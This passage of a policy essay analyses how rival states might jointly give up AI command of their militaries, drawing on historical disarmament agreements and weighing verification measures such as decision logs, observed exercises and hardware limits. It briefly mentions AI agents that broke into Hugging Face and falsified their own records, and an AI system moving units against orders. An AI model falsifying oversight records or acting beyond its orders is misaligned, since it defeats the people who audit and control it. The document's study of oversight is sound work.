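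In 2026 the AI 2027 team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a different scenario that describes what the team thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development and spend a cautious decade making advanced systems safe, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The governments make their deal before any AI is capable enough to make it for them. Two rivals with AI in command would have a similar reason to negotiate early, while they still had diplomats and officers who could judge a draft treaty without consulting the AI whose authority it would end.

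## Past agreements between rivals to disarm together

Nobody has negotiated a mutual rollback of AI command, but rival states have tried several times to give up other forces together. This section compares four attempts by what each side gave up, who moved first, how they checked each other, how quickly either could have reversed course, and how the arrangement ended. None had an outside guarantor like those that helped factions in civil wars disarm. Three led to large cuts, and one, the Baruch Plan of 1946, led to none.

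### Warships on the Great Lakes

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on Lake Ontario that could never have reached the sea. In 1814 the British launched the *St. Lawrence*, which had more guns than Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar, and the Americans began two ships to match it.

According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rush-Bagot Agreement*, relations were still strained after the war when James Monroe, the American secretary of state, proposed naval limits on the lakes in 1816. Britain accepted the following spring. The Government of Canada's *Rush-Bagot Agreement* reproduces the two short notes, dated April 28 and 29, 1817, that make up the agreement. Each side would keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. None could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Both governments would dismantle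 all their other warships there "forthwith" and build no more, and either could withdraw on six months' notice.

The Americans made the first proposal, but neither side had to disarm first. The notes contain no provision for inspection. The ships lay in small harbor towns where anyone could see them, and by August the Niagara Spectator's *Naval force on the Lakes* was reporting that the British had begun dismantling theirs. It added that the arrangement saved both governments a great deal of money.

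Both sides kept the means to rearm for a while. Britain laid up its largest ships at Kingston and didn't sell the *St. Lawrence* until 1832. The Americans kept one of their largest warships, the *New Orleans*, unfinished under a wooden shed until 1883. Britain also kept preparing for war on land, where the agreement set no limits. It built a new fort at Kingston and dug the Rideau Canal so that supplies could reach Lake Ontario without passing along the American border.

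Both countries later broke the limits. Britain armed extra vessels after the Canadian rebellions of 1837, and in 1843 the United States launched an iron steamer of nearly 600 tons on Lake Erie. Neither government treated this as a reason to abandon the agreement. It came closest to ending in 1864, when Confederate agents were raiding the northern states from Canada. Secretary of State William Seward announced that the United States would withdraw but, as the Naval Marine Archive recounts, canceled the announcement before the six-month notice period ended. The agreement is still in force, though the two governments have reinterpreted it, for example in an exchange of notes in 1946.

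### Battleships after the First World War

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large new battle fleets. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that November by naming the ships each country should scrap. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he first offered to give up 15 American capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million, as well as 15 older ones. The offer depended on the other countries giving up ships too. Hughes said it would be unfair to ask any one navy to do so alone.

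The five powers signed a treaty on February 6, 1922. These are its limits on total tonnage, from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924):

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
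| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start one for ten years. Hughes's plan would have removed about 1.88 million tons of capital ships from the three largest navies. The conference let each of them keep or build a few more ships, and Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the final cut at more than 1.6 million tons. Much of that tonnage was unfinished or only planned, so the cut in working fleets was smaller.

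Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of American strength, the minimum it thought necessary to win a battle in the western Pacific. Japan settled for 60 percent in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet crossing the ocean would then have no strong base near Japan. In Jervis's terms, the bargain gave defense the advantage, because neither navy could easily attack the other at home. Code-breakers also helped the Americans by reading Japanese cables, which confirmed that Tokyo would accept the lower ratio.

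The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed the capital ships that each country could keep, including 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the countries had to make the ships to be scrapped unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either their armor or their engines. Within 18 months, they had to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Rebuilding them would have taken years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each government had to report the dates and dimensions of any replacement ship. In a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, Roger Dingman writes that the navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty required.

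### The shift to cruisers and the Japanese withdrawal

Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the conference could not agree, largely because Britain and France quarreled over submarines. The treaty capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies promptly began building cruisers up to that size. According to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Japan's cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than the American ones, and its admirals meant them as substitutes for battleships. Some of the Japanese cruisers were also well over 10,000 tons, which other navies had no way to check, though they could count the ships.

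The treaty also led countries to spend money on aircraft carriers, since most had little carrier tonnage and were allowed to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) traces the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and Japan's *Akagi* to unfinished battle cruisers. *Akagi* later led the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. Another, in London in 1930, succeeded by allowing Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller ships overall but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The Japanese navy's hard-liners were furious. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved, and a few weeks after its approval a gunman fatally wounded him. Supporters of the treaties gradually lost influence in the navy.

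On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito objected to the ratio system itself and insisted that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that nations were entitled to equal security, which did not mean equal armaments because their defensive needs differed. Japanese delegates walked out of the last talks in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built.

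Costlow argues that the treaties contributed to Japan's decision to attack in 1941. Congress was reluctant to build even the ships they allowed, partly because it expected further limits, so Japan saw a chance to strike before American rearmament took effect. But the treaties did not oblige Congress to keep the navy below their limits, and voters in the 1920s wanted lower spending anyway. Dingman notes that the restrictions also pushed American admirals to rethink carriers and submarines, which helped them win the war. The two-year notice period also helped. Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to authorize more than a hundred new ships in 1934, so the United States was already rebuilding when the limits ended.

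### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Once this system was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, countries would stop making bombs and destroy the ones they had. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto punishment for a violation.

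Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union with a draft convention to ban atomic weapons. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, reports that the convention would have required states to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, with international controls to come later.

Each order left a different country exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then found a reason not to destroy them, Moscow could have done nothing about it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one. A delegate answering Soviet criticism in a later United Nations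 debate described the American condition, under which a state with bombs would not have to destroy them until it was satisfied that no other nation could make any.

Finding secret factories in a closed country would have been harder than counting bombs. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former director of the French Atomic Energy Commission, writes that the United States had only about six bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, so it could not have hidden many. In 1947 Moscow offered to accept periodic inspection of the plants that governments declared, but this would not have exposed undeclared ones.

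On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American plan by 10 votes to none. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reports that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan went no further, and in 1948 the commission announced that it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

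A different order might not have saved the plan, because the dispute over sequence, even if real, may not have been the main obstacle. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In a passage quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is one official's memory, but it fits with Stalin's crash program.

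### Osgood's small announced steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought negotiations failed because each side waited for the other to move. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one government instead publicly announce a series of small concessions, carry out each on schedule whether or not the rival had promised anything, and invite the rival to respond in kind. He called this Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

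To limit the risk, Osgood proposed that the government keep its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to defend itself. Its steps should be easy for the rival to verify, and should grow only if the rival reciprocated. It should continue for a while even without a response, so that the rival could not dismiss the first step as a trick. If the rival took advantage, the government should resist there and then resume its concessions elsewhere.

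Supporters of announced concessions point to June 1963, when Kennedy said the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev responded by promising to stop producing strategic bombers, and by August the two countries had set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the "Kennedy experiment." But the Cuban missile crisis had ended only a few months earlier, so both leaders already had a strong reason to reduce tensions. A 1978 review by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold found that players in laboratory games also tend to cooperate more after announced concessions, but those players were mostly students with little at stake.

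One objection is that an ambitious rival will accept every concession and offer nothing. Osgood's answer was to keep the early steps small, but that makes them weaker signals. Kydd and Glaser's reasoning about signals of peace implies that a concession cannot show a government is peaceful if an aggressor could make it with almost no sacrifice. A rival can also dismiss a large concession. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

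### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest cuts made by a method like Osgood's came at the end of the Cold War. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer.

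Mikhail Gorbachev replied on October 5 with similar promises covering nuclear artillery, short-range missiles, land mines and weapons at sea. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, confirmed these promises and added others, including one to destroy half of Russia's air-launched tactical warheads. By May 1992 Russia had moved the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics to its own territory. In eight months the two countries had moved thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections.

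Bush departed from Osgood's advice by starting with a very large step, which he could do because the weapons had lost most of their value to him. After German reunification, an American short-range missile fired from western Germany would have landed in a friendly country. The United States lost almost nothing by giving these weapons up alone, so P − S in the earlier game was close to zero and Bush needed hardly any confidence in Moscow.

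Moscow had its own reasons to accept. In August 1991 Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and thousands of warheads lay in republics about to become independent. Officials in both countries feared that someone might steal or seize warheads. In the extended game, that danger works like *m*, the expected harm from a state's own system. A state that might lose control of its arsenal can be better off giving it up, whatever its rival does.

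The lack of inspection mattered more later. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000, so nobody outside Russia could work out how many it had destroyed. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that these were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. In 2005 Moscow said it had cut the stockpile by three quarters. Russia has since deployed the Iskander, a short-range ground-launched missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, although Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate warheads for such missiles. In 2023 it announced that it had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, one of the republics from which it had withdrawn them in 1992.

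Even so, the initiatives removed most of the weapons that worried officials in 1991. Russia now has perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, a small fraction of even the lowest estimate for the Soviet Union.

### What the successful agreements had in common

| | Rush-Bagot, 1817 | Washington treaty, 1922 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given up | Lake warships | Capital ships, built or planned | Nothing | Thousands of tactical nuclear weapons |
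| First move | Americans proposed; both cut together | Americans proposed; all cut together | Each wanted the other to go first | Americans announced cuts alone |
| Checks | Public view | Named ships, reports, public view | International inspection planned | None beyond each side's own intelligence |
| Time to reverse | Months; six months' notice | Years; two years' notice | Did not arise | Quick for stored weapons, slow for destroyed ones |
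| End | Still in force | Japan withdrew; expired in 1936 | Deadlock by 1948 | Never formally ended; Russia's compliance in doubt |

In all three successful agreements, each government could have survived if the other had cheated. Britain still had the world's strongest ocean navy in 1817, Japan's home waters were safer after 1922 because America had no fortified base nearby, and in 1991 both countries had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, so under the order of steps in Baruch's plan it would have had to trust the United States to give up the weapon it feared.

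The successful agreements also covered weapons that both sides had, so each could give up a ship or a shell in exchange for a similar one. In 1946 the United States would have given up bombs and the Soviet Union a secret program to make them, and nobody could say how much of one was a fair trade for part of the other. American scientists would also still have known how to build a bomb after the United States destroyed its last one.

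In the three successes, governments already had reason to want fewer of the weapons they agreed to limit. The lake ships were expensive and useless anywhere else, and the Washington treaty's signatories were short of money. By contrast, neither Stalin nor Truman wanted to be without the bomb.

Three successes and one failure are too few to show which condition mattered most, especially since the failure, the Baruch Plan, lacked all of them. Earlier failures add a little evidence. Hughes reminded the Washington delegates that the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions in favor of limiting arms, and that Germany had been absolutely opposed to discussing the subject in 1907. The great powers already had comparable armies and battleships that anyone could count, so those conditions were not enough when a major power did not want limits.

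### Countable objects

Rush-Bagot and the Washington treaty relied on the fact that warships were large and took years to build. Governments could list the ships by name, naval attachés and newspaper reporters could see whether they were still there, and neither side could secretly replace one before the other had time to react. Verification was weaker for important properties that observers couldn't see, such as the weight of Japan's cruisers.

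For a similar reason, Hughes's own planners set no limit on naval aircraft in the American proposal, because manufacturers could readily adapt certain commercial types for the navy. AI command would be harder still to limit, since the same software can serve a civilian purpose, give advice or issue orders, and copies of it don't need a large facility such as a dockyard.

The initiatives of 1991 show that rivals can sometimes disarm without counting each other's weapons. Nobody could count the nuclear artillery shells inside closed depots, but a few hundred hidden shells would not have changed the balance between two countries that could already destroy each other. Inspection matters less when cheating brings a smaller advantage. Rivals might therefore not need strict checks on AI systems that plan supply convoys, but they probably would for systems that direct offensives.

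### Whether the rivalry had already eased

A skeptic could say that the agreements succeeded because the governments had already decided not to compete. Costlow makes this argument about the 1922 treaty, saying that it only recorded what each country would have done anyway. In 1919 Britain had told its military to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Congress was already looking for savings, and Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, privately admitted that Japan could not afford the fleet it had planned and that he wanted a chance to scrap the plan.

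The objection is strongest for 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was three months from dissolution. It is weaker for 1817, because Britain and the United States kept fortifying the border and faced several more war scares, yet the limits on the lakes remained in place. It is also weaker for 1922, when Japan's navy still saw the United States as an enemy. Costlow himself reports that the navy's planners changed the United States from a "hypothetical" adversary to an "inevitable" one at about the time of the treaty.

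Governments that are tired of paying for an arms race may still continue it if each expects the others to. The senior naval officials in Tokyo whom Katō consulted during the talks warned that if the conference failed, a much more intense shipbuilding race would follow, which Japan could not win. The treaty let three governments that already wanted to save money do so at the same time. It could not hold them to the agreement once Japan's leaders wanted something else, and it lasted less than fourteen years.

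Two undefeated rivals that distrusted each other after a war fought under AI command would resemble the naval powers of 1921 more than Washington and Moscow in 1991. If both were worried enough about the cost of keeping AI command, or about losing control of it, they might agree to limits while remaining rivals. They would also have to expect that one of them might eventually withdraw, and keep enough trained officers to be ready if that happened.

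## Agreeing and checking a mutual return to human command

Two rivals that wanted to give up AI command together would have to agree on what human command means, and then each would have to check that the other had returned to it. The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on military AI, but neither has promised anything that the other could check.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

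In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House account quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Beijing described the meeting in much the same terms. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV News, the two leaders also favored developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment is narrow, but both governments published it and it covers one identifiable decision. It does not bar an AI system from advising on that decision, or from directing the conventional battle that forces a president to make it.

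President Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account is right. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements and said it would not affect the two countries' competition over AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

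The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It reports no remarks by him on military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day, but the provisions described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) concern nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of officials. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some guardrails for AI were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's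 *Τραμπ*.

The public evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is therefore mostly one official's television interview, and its value depends on two words that nobody has defined. One is "involved," from Bessent's statement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Read literally, that would permit AI command, because a president could order an offensive and let an AI system run it from the first hour. Volný, a Czech news site, points out that Washington has not explained whether a human would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Even if a human approved every strike, an AI could still be in command if it had designed the campaign.

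The other word, "major," would let each government call its own AI-directed blockade or cyberattack minor. Cold War diplomats defined the word with a number. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to announce "major military manoeuvres" in advance, meaning those with more than 25,000 troops. A government could stay just below that limit, but observers could at least count the soldiers. A comparable limit for AI might set the size of the force a system may direct or the distance at which it may order strikes.

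Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that China's army has sought AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. An agreement without clear limits would be least effective at restraining commanders when they had to decide quickly.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments had held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and the next was due by November 2026. Lonergan classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She notes that they are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification.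 If an AI system moved units against orders during a rollback, a government could use the channel to tell its rival that this was a fault and not an attack, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks in Geneva concern individual weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and that 163 states had called in October for negotiations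 on one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate," so the conference settled on "develop," according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

Even a strong treaty might not cover AI command, because, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, it would probably apply to weapons and not to the software that plans a campaign. The talks could still help two rivals by producing an accepted definition of human control. They also face a problem of evidence, since public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

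### Why human command is hard to verify

An agreement to return to human command would have to restrict what armed forces use rather than what they possess, because nobody can prove that no copy of a program exists. A government could let inspectors watch it delete its AI command system while keeping a copy on a few drives in a safe. A navy in 1922 could not have hidden a battleship this way. Use leaves more traces than possession, since an army under human command needs planning staffs, schools to train them and time to pass orders down, all of which an army under AI command may have let shrink.

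Human approval is hard to verify because it can be a formality. In September, CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a merchant ship on the high seas because of an AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV News, an officer rechecked the intelligence at the last moment and discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An inspector who had looked at the file an hour earlier would have found a human analyst and human officers preparing a boarding, with no sign that the reason for it came from a machine.

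Better evidence would be how long officers took over each decision, whether they had information from outside the system, and how often they rejected its advice. A government that wanted to cheat could fake most of this by programming a ten-minute pause before each approval and telling officers to reject every twentieth recommendation on some minor point. Cheating becomes much more expensive if the government must also produce thousands of trained officers who can do the work.

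### What inspection gives away

Thorough inspection would catch more cheating, but it would also show a rival where the headquarters are, how they communicate and how quickly they can react. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is uncommon. They say an agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If the monitoring needed for assurance would threaten that security, no agreement is possible, even when both governments would gain from one. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power arming between the world wars and in the Cold War.

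Iraq's fear of inspectors had some basis. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked undercover on the UN teams looking for its weapons. During the Cold War, satellites eased the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. Moscow refused for decades to let inspectors travel freely on its territory, and the first limits on missile launchers, in 1972, depended on satellites that could count silos from orbit. A satellite photograph shows where a silo is but reveals little else that would help an attacker.

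Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they argue that arms control can still work for such technology, depending on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely to detect a violation when the uses look alike, but a close look reveals many of the inspected state's other secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Cooperation is hardest when both are true.

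An agreement to give up AI command seems hard to check. The same model might translate documents, schedule trains and direct a corps, so inspectors could struggle to tell military from civilian use. Its connections would run through intelligence, supply and the firing of weapons, so inspecting them could reveal much about the rest of the armed forces. Battleships were easier to check, because a visitor could tell one from a merchant ship and measure it without learning much about the rest of the navy.

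States can sometimes make a technology easier to distinguish by changing its design. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles should have visible differences from other bombers that were related to their function. Two rivals might likewise require that any computer giving advice at a headquarters have no connection to the network that carries orders. An inspector could check the wiring in an afternoon without reading any orders. But a technician could restore the connection just as quickly, so the rule would work only if inspectors came often and without warning.

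### What different checks would reveal

Exchanging doctrine would be the easiest measure. Each government would give the other its rules on which orders need a human decision, who may make it and what that person must see first. This would expose disagreements over what words like "involved" mean before a crisis did. Each side could also compare the rules with things it can observe, such as whether the other's staff colleges were enrolling more officers. The documents would not show whether commanders followed them.

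A published doctrine might bind a government slightly, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine such promises in a harder case, in which the United States tries to persuade its rivals that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. They add that even a sincere promise might not reassure rivals, because a state's conduct while others can resist it is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and because its leaders or their aims may change.

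Both problems apply to AI command, though the shift in power would probably be smaller. But Patell and Guest also point out that a rival need not be certain of the other side's compliance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, so a modest increase in its confidence could be enough. In the earlier game, a government that put its rival's chance of giving up AI command at 60 percent needed to raise that estimate only to two thirds.

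Observed exercises would test whether a state could return to human command. Each side would invite the other's officers to watch a human staff plan and direct a large force for a week with the AI system disconnected. The visitors could change the scenario halfway through, so that a plan prepared by machine in advance would be of little use. There is a precedent for letting a rival's officers watch, since in 1986 the Helsinki states agreed in Stockholm to invite observers to large exercises and to accept short-notice inspections that they could not refuse. The ability to return to human command is hard to fake, but an exercise could not show that a state had actually made the change at its real headquarters. It would also reveal how slow the state's staffs were, and a state still rebuilding them would have good reason to keep the visitors away.

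Protected decision logs would bring the checks closer to the real headquarters. For each order, a recorder would store the system's recommendation, what the officer saw, how long he took and what he decided. It would then send the rival a digital fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters computed from the file. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different string. From time to time, inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random and ask to read the matching records.

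Inspectors may need to open only a small sample of orders. Suppose a headquarters issues 1,000 orders a month and no human really decided 50 of them. If the records show the difference, inspectors who open 50 orders at random have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of these. If there are only ten, the chance falls to about 40 percent. The logs would not include orders sent through another channel, and a careful cheat could pass off an officer's signature as a decision. The AI system would also have to be prevented from writing to the recorder, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified some of their own records. And because recent orders are secret, each side would want to let inspectors open only old ones, which would delay the discovery of cheating.

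Limits on computing hardware apply to the one part of an AI system that inspectors can count. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how they would work in *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese pause. Each side would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers would train new models only in audited facilities. Training a leading model takes an enormous data center, which is hard to hide, but running a finished one takes far less equipment. Hardware limits could therefore slow the development of a better command system, but they would not show whether an army was using the one it had. Counting the machines at a headquarters would not show this either, because its officers could connect to computers hundreds of miles away.

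Staged withdrawal is more a way of ordering the other steps than a check in itself. Both sides might begin by training human staffs and showing them to each other in exercises while the AI systems remained in command. They could then return offensive operations to humans, and missile defense last. The early stages would be weak evidence of the other side's intentions, because an aggressive state may be willing to behave well until it can gain by stopping, as Patell and Guest warn about promises.

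A longer process also gives technology more time to change. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so his administration would probably find it easier to accept exchanges of doctrine and visits to exercises than international inspectors in its headquarters or data centers.

### Whether a cheater would have time to win

Inspection does not have to prevent cheating. It has to reveal it early enough for the other side to respond. Let D be the number of days before the victim detects a breakout and V the days it then needs to restore its own AI command or an equally good defense. Let C be the days the cheater needs to restore AI command, and E the days it needs after that to turn its lead into a gain that the victim cannot reverse. The agreement is safe if

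D + V < C + E

Suppose that detecting cheating takes 14 days and each side needs 20 days to restore its system. The cheater then needs another 30 days to exploit its lead: 25 to plan and quietly move forces into place, and 5 of open fighting. Cheating fails because the victim is ready on day 34, before the cheater can win on day 50. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented.

| Case | D + V | C + E | Result |
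|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 + 20 = 34 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Safe by 16 days |
| Victim needs 60 days to restore | 14 + 60 = 74 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Fails by 24 days |
| Detection takes 90 days | 90 + 20 = 110 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Fails by 60 days |
| Nearby island, which the cheater can seize in 5 days | 14 + 20 = 34 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Fails by 9 days |

If the victim needed 60 days to prepare, better inspection could not save the agreement, because the victim would not be ready until day 60 even if it learned of the breakout on the first day. If it needs 20 days but detection takes 90, it would in practice learn of the breakout from the attack itself, on day 45, and have only five days to prepare.

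If both sides need equally long to restore their systems, V and C cancel out, and the agreement is safe whenever detection takes less time than exploiting the lead. The same terms could therefore protect a homeland but not an island, which may take less time to seize. Rivals could respond by keeping forces away from the island, so that an attacker would need weeks to assemble an invasion in plain view.

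The formula treats detection as if it took a fixed time, but inspections sometimes find nothing. In the starting case the victim must learn of the breakout by day 30, because it needs 20 days before day 50. How likely detection must be depends on how tempting cheating is. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out a related case in which two countries pause the development of more capable AI. In the letters of the earlier game, Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint (R), 3.2 for a breakout that the other side fails to answer (T), 1.0 if both race (P) and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances (S). A cheater who is caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches

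(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2

or about 32 percent. In Gan's model, inspectors find a breach at random, at a steady average rate. For a 32 percent chance within 30 days, they would need to find an ongoing breach after 78 days on average, which is not very demanding.

But a cheater who tried anyway would then have a 68 percent chance of success. A government that wanted to survive a mistaken or reckless rival, as well as discourage a calculating one, might want to limit that chance to 10 percent. Its inspectors would then have to find a breach in 13 days on average. Such intensive inspections would expose much more, sharpening the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

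Detection also deters only if the victim would respond. Under Gan's payoffs, it would, because racing yields 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when both sides race. If that chance rose above about 53 percent, waiting would be better and the threat to restart would not be credible. A government that feared its own AI system might be in that position, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to comply.

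### How an agreement can weaken while both sides comply

An arrangement that is safe when rivals sign it may become unsafe even if both comply. In Gan's model, the leading country starts about six months ahead. If it pauses, a rival that secretly continues from the start needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a breach that begins after one year of compliance succeeds in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years succeeds in 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breach would therefore be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

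A shorter window requires more frequent inspection, and each country will pay for inspection only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible. If the two countries shared safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, because nobody has measured the payoffs. The model counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the danger of revealing secrets, so the real limits might be tighter.

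An agreement to end AI command would probably face a similar time limit. If civilian AI kept improving while both armies were under human command, a cheater might one day adapt a commercial system in 3 days instead of restoring its old one in 20. If the victim still needed 20 days, the starting case would fail by one day, at 34 against 33. Gan finds that time runs out sooner when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two undefeated rivals might well be evenly matched after a long war. They would need regular dates on which to shorten the inspection interval or, if they could not, to end the agreement in an orderly way.

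### Keeping a reserve

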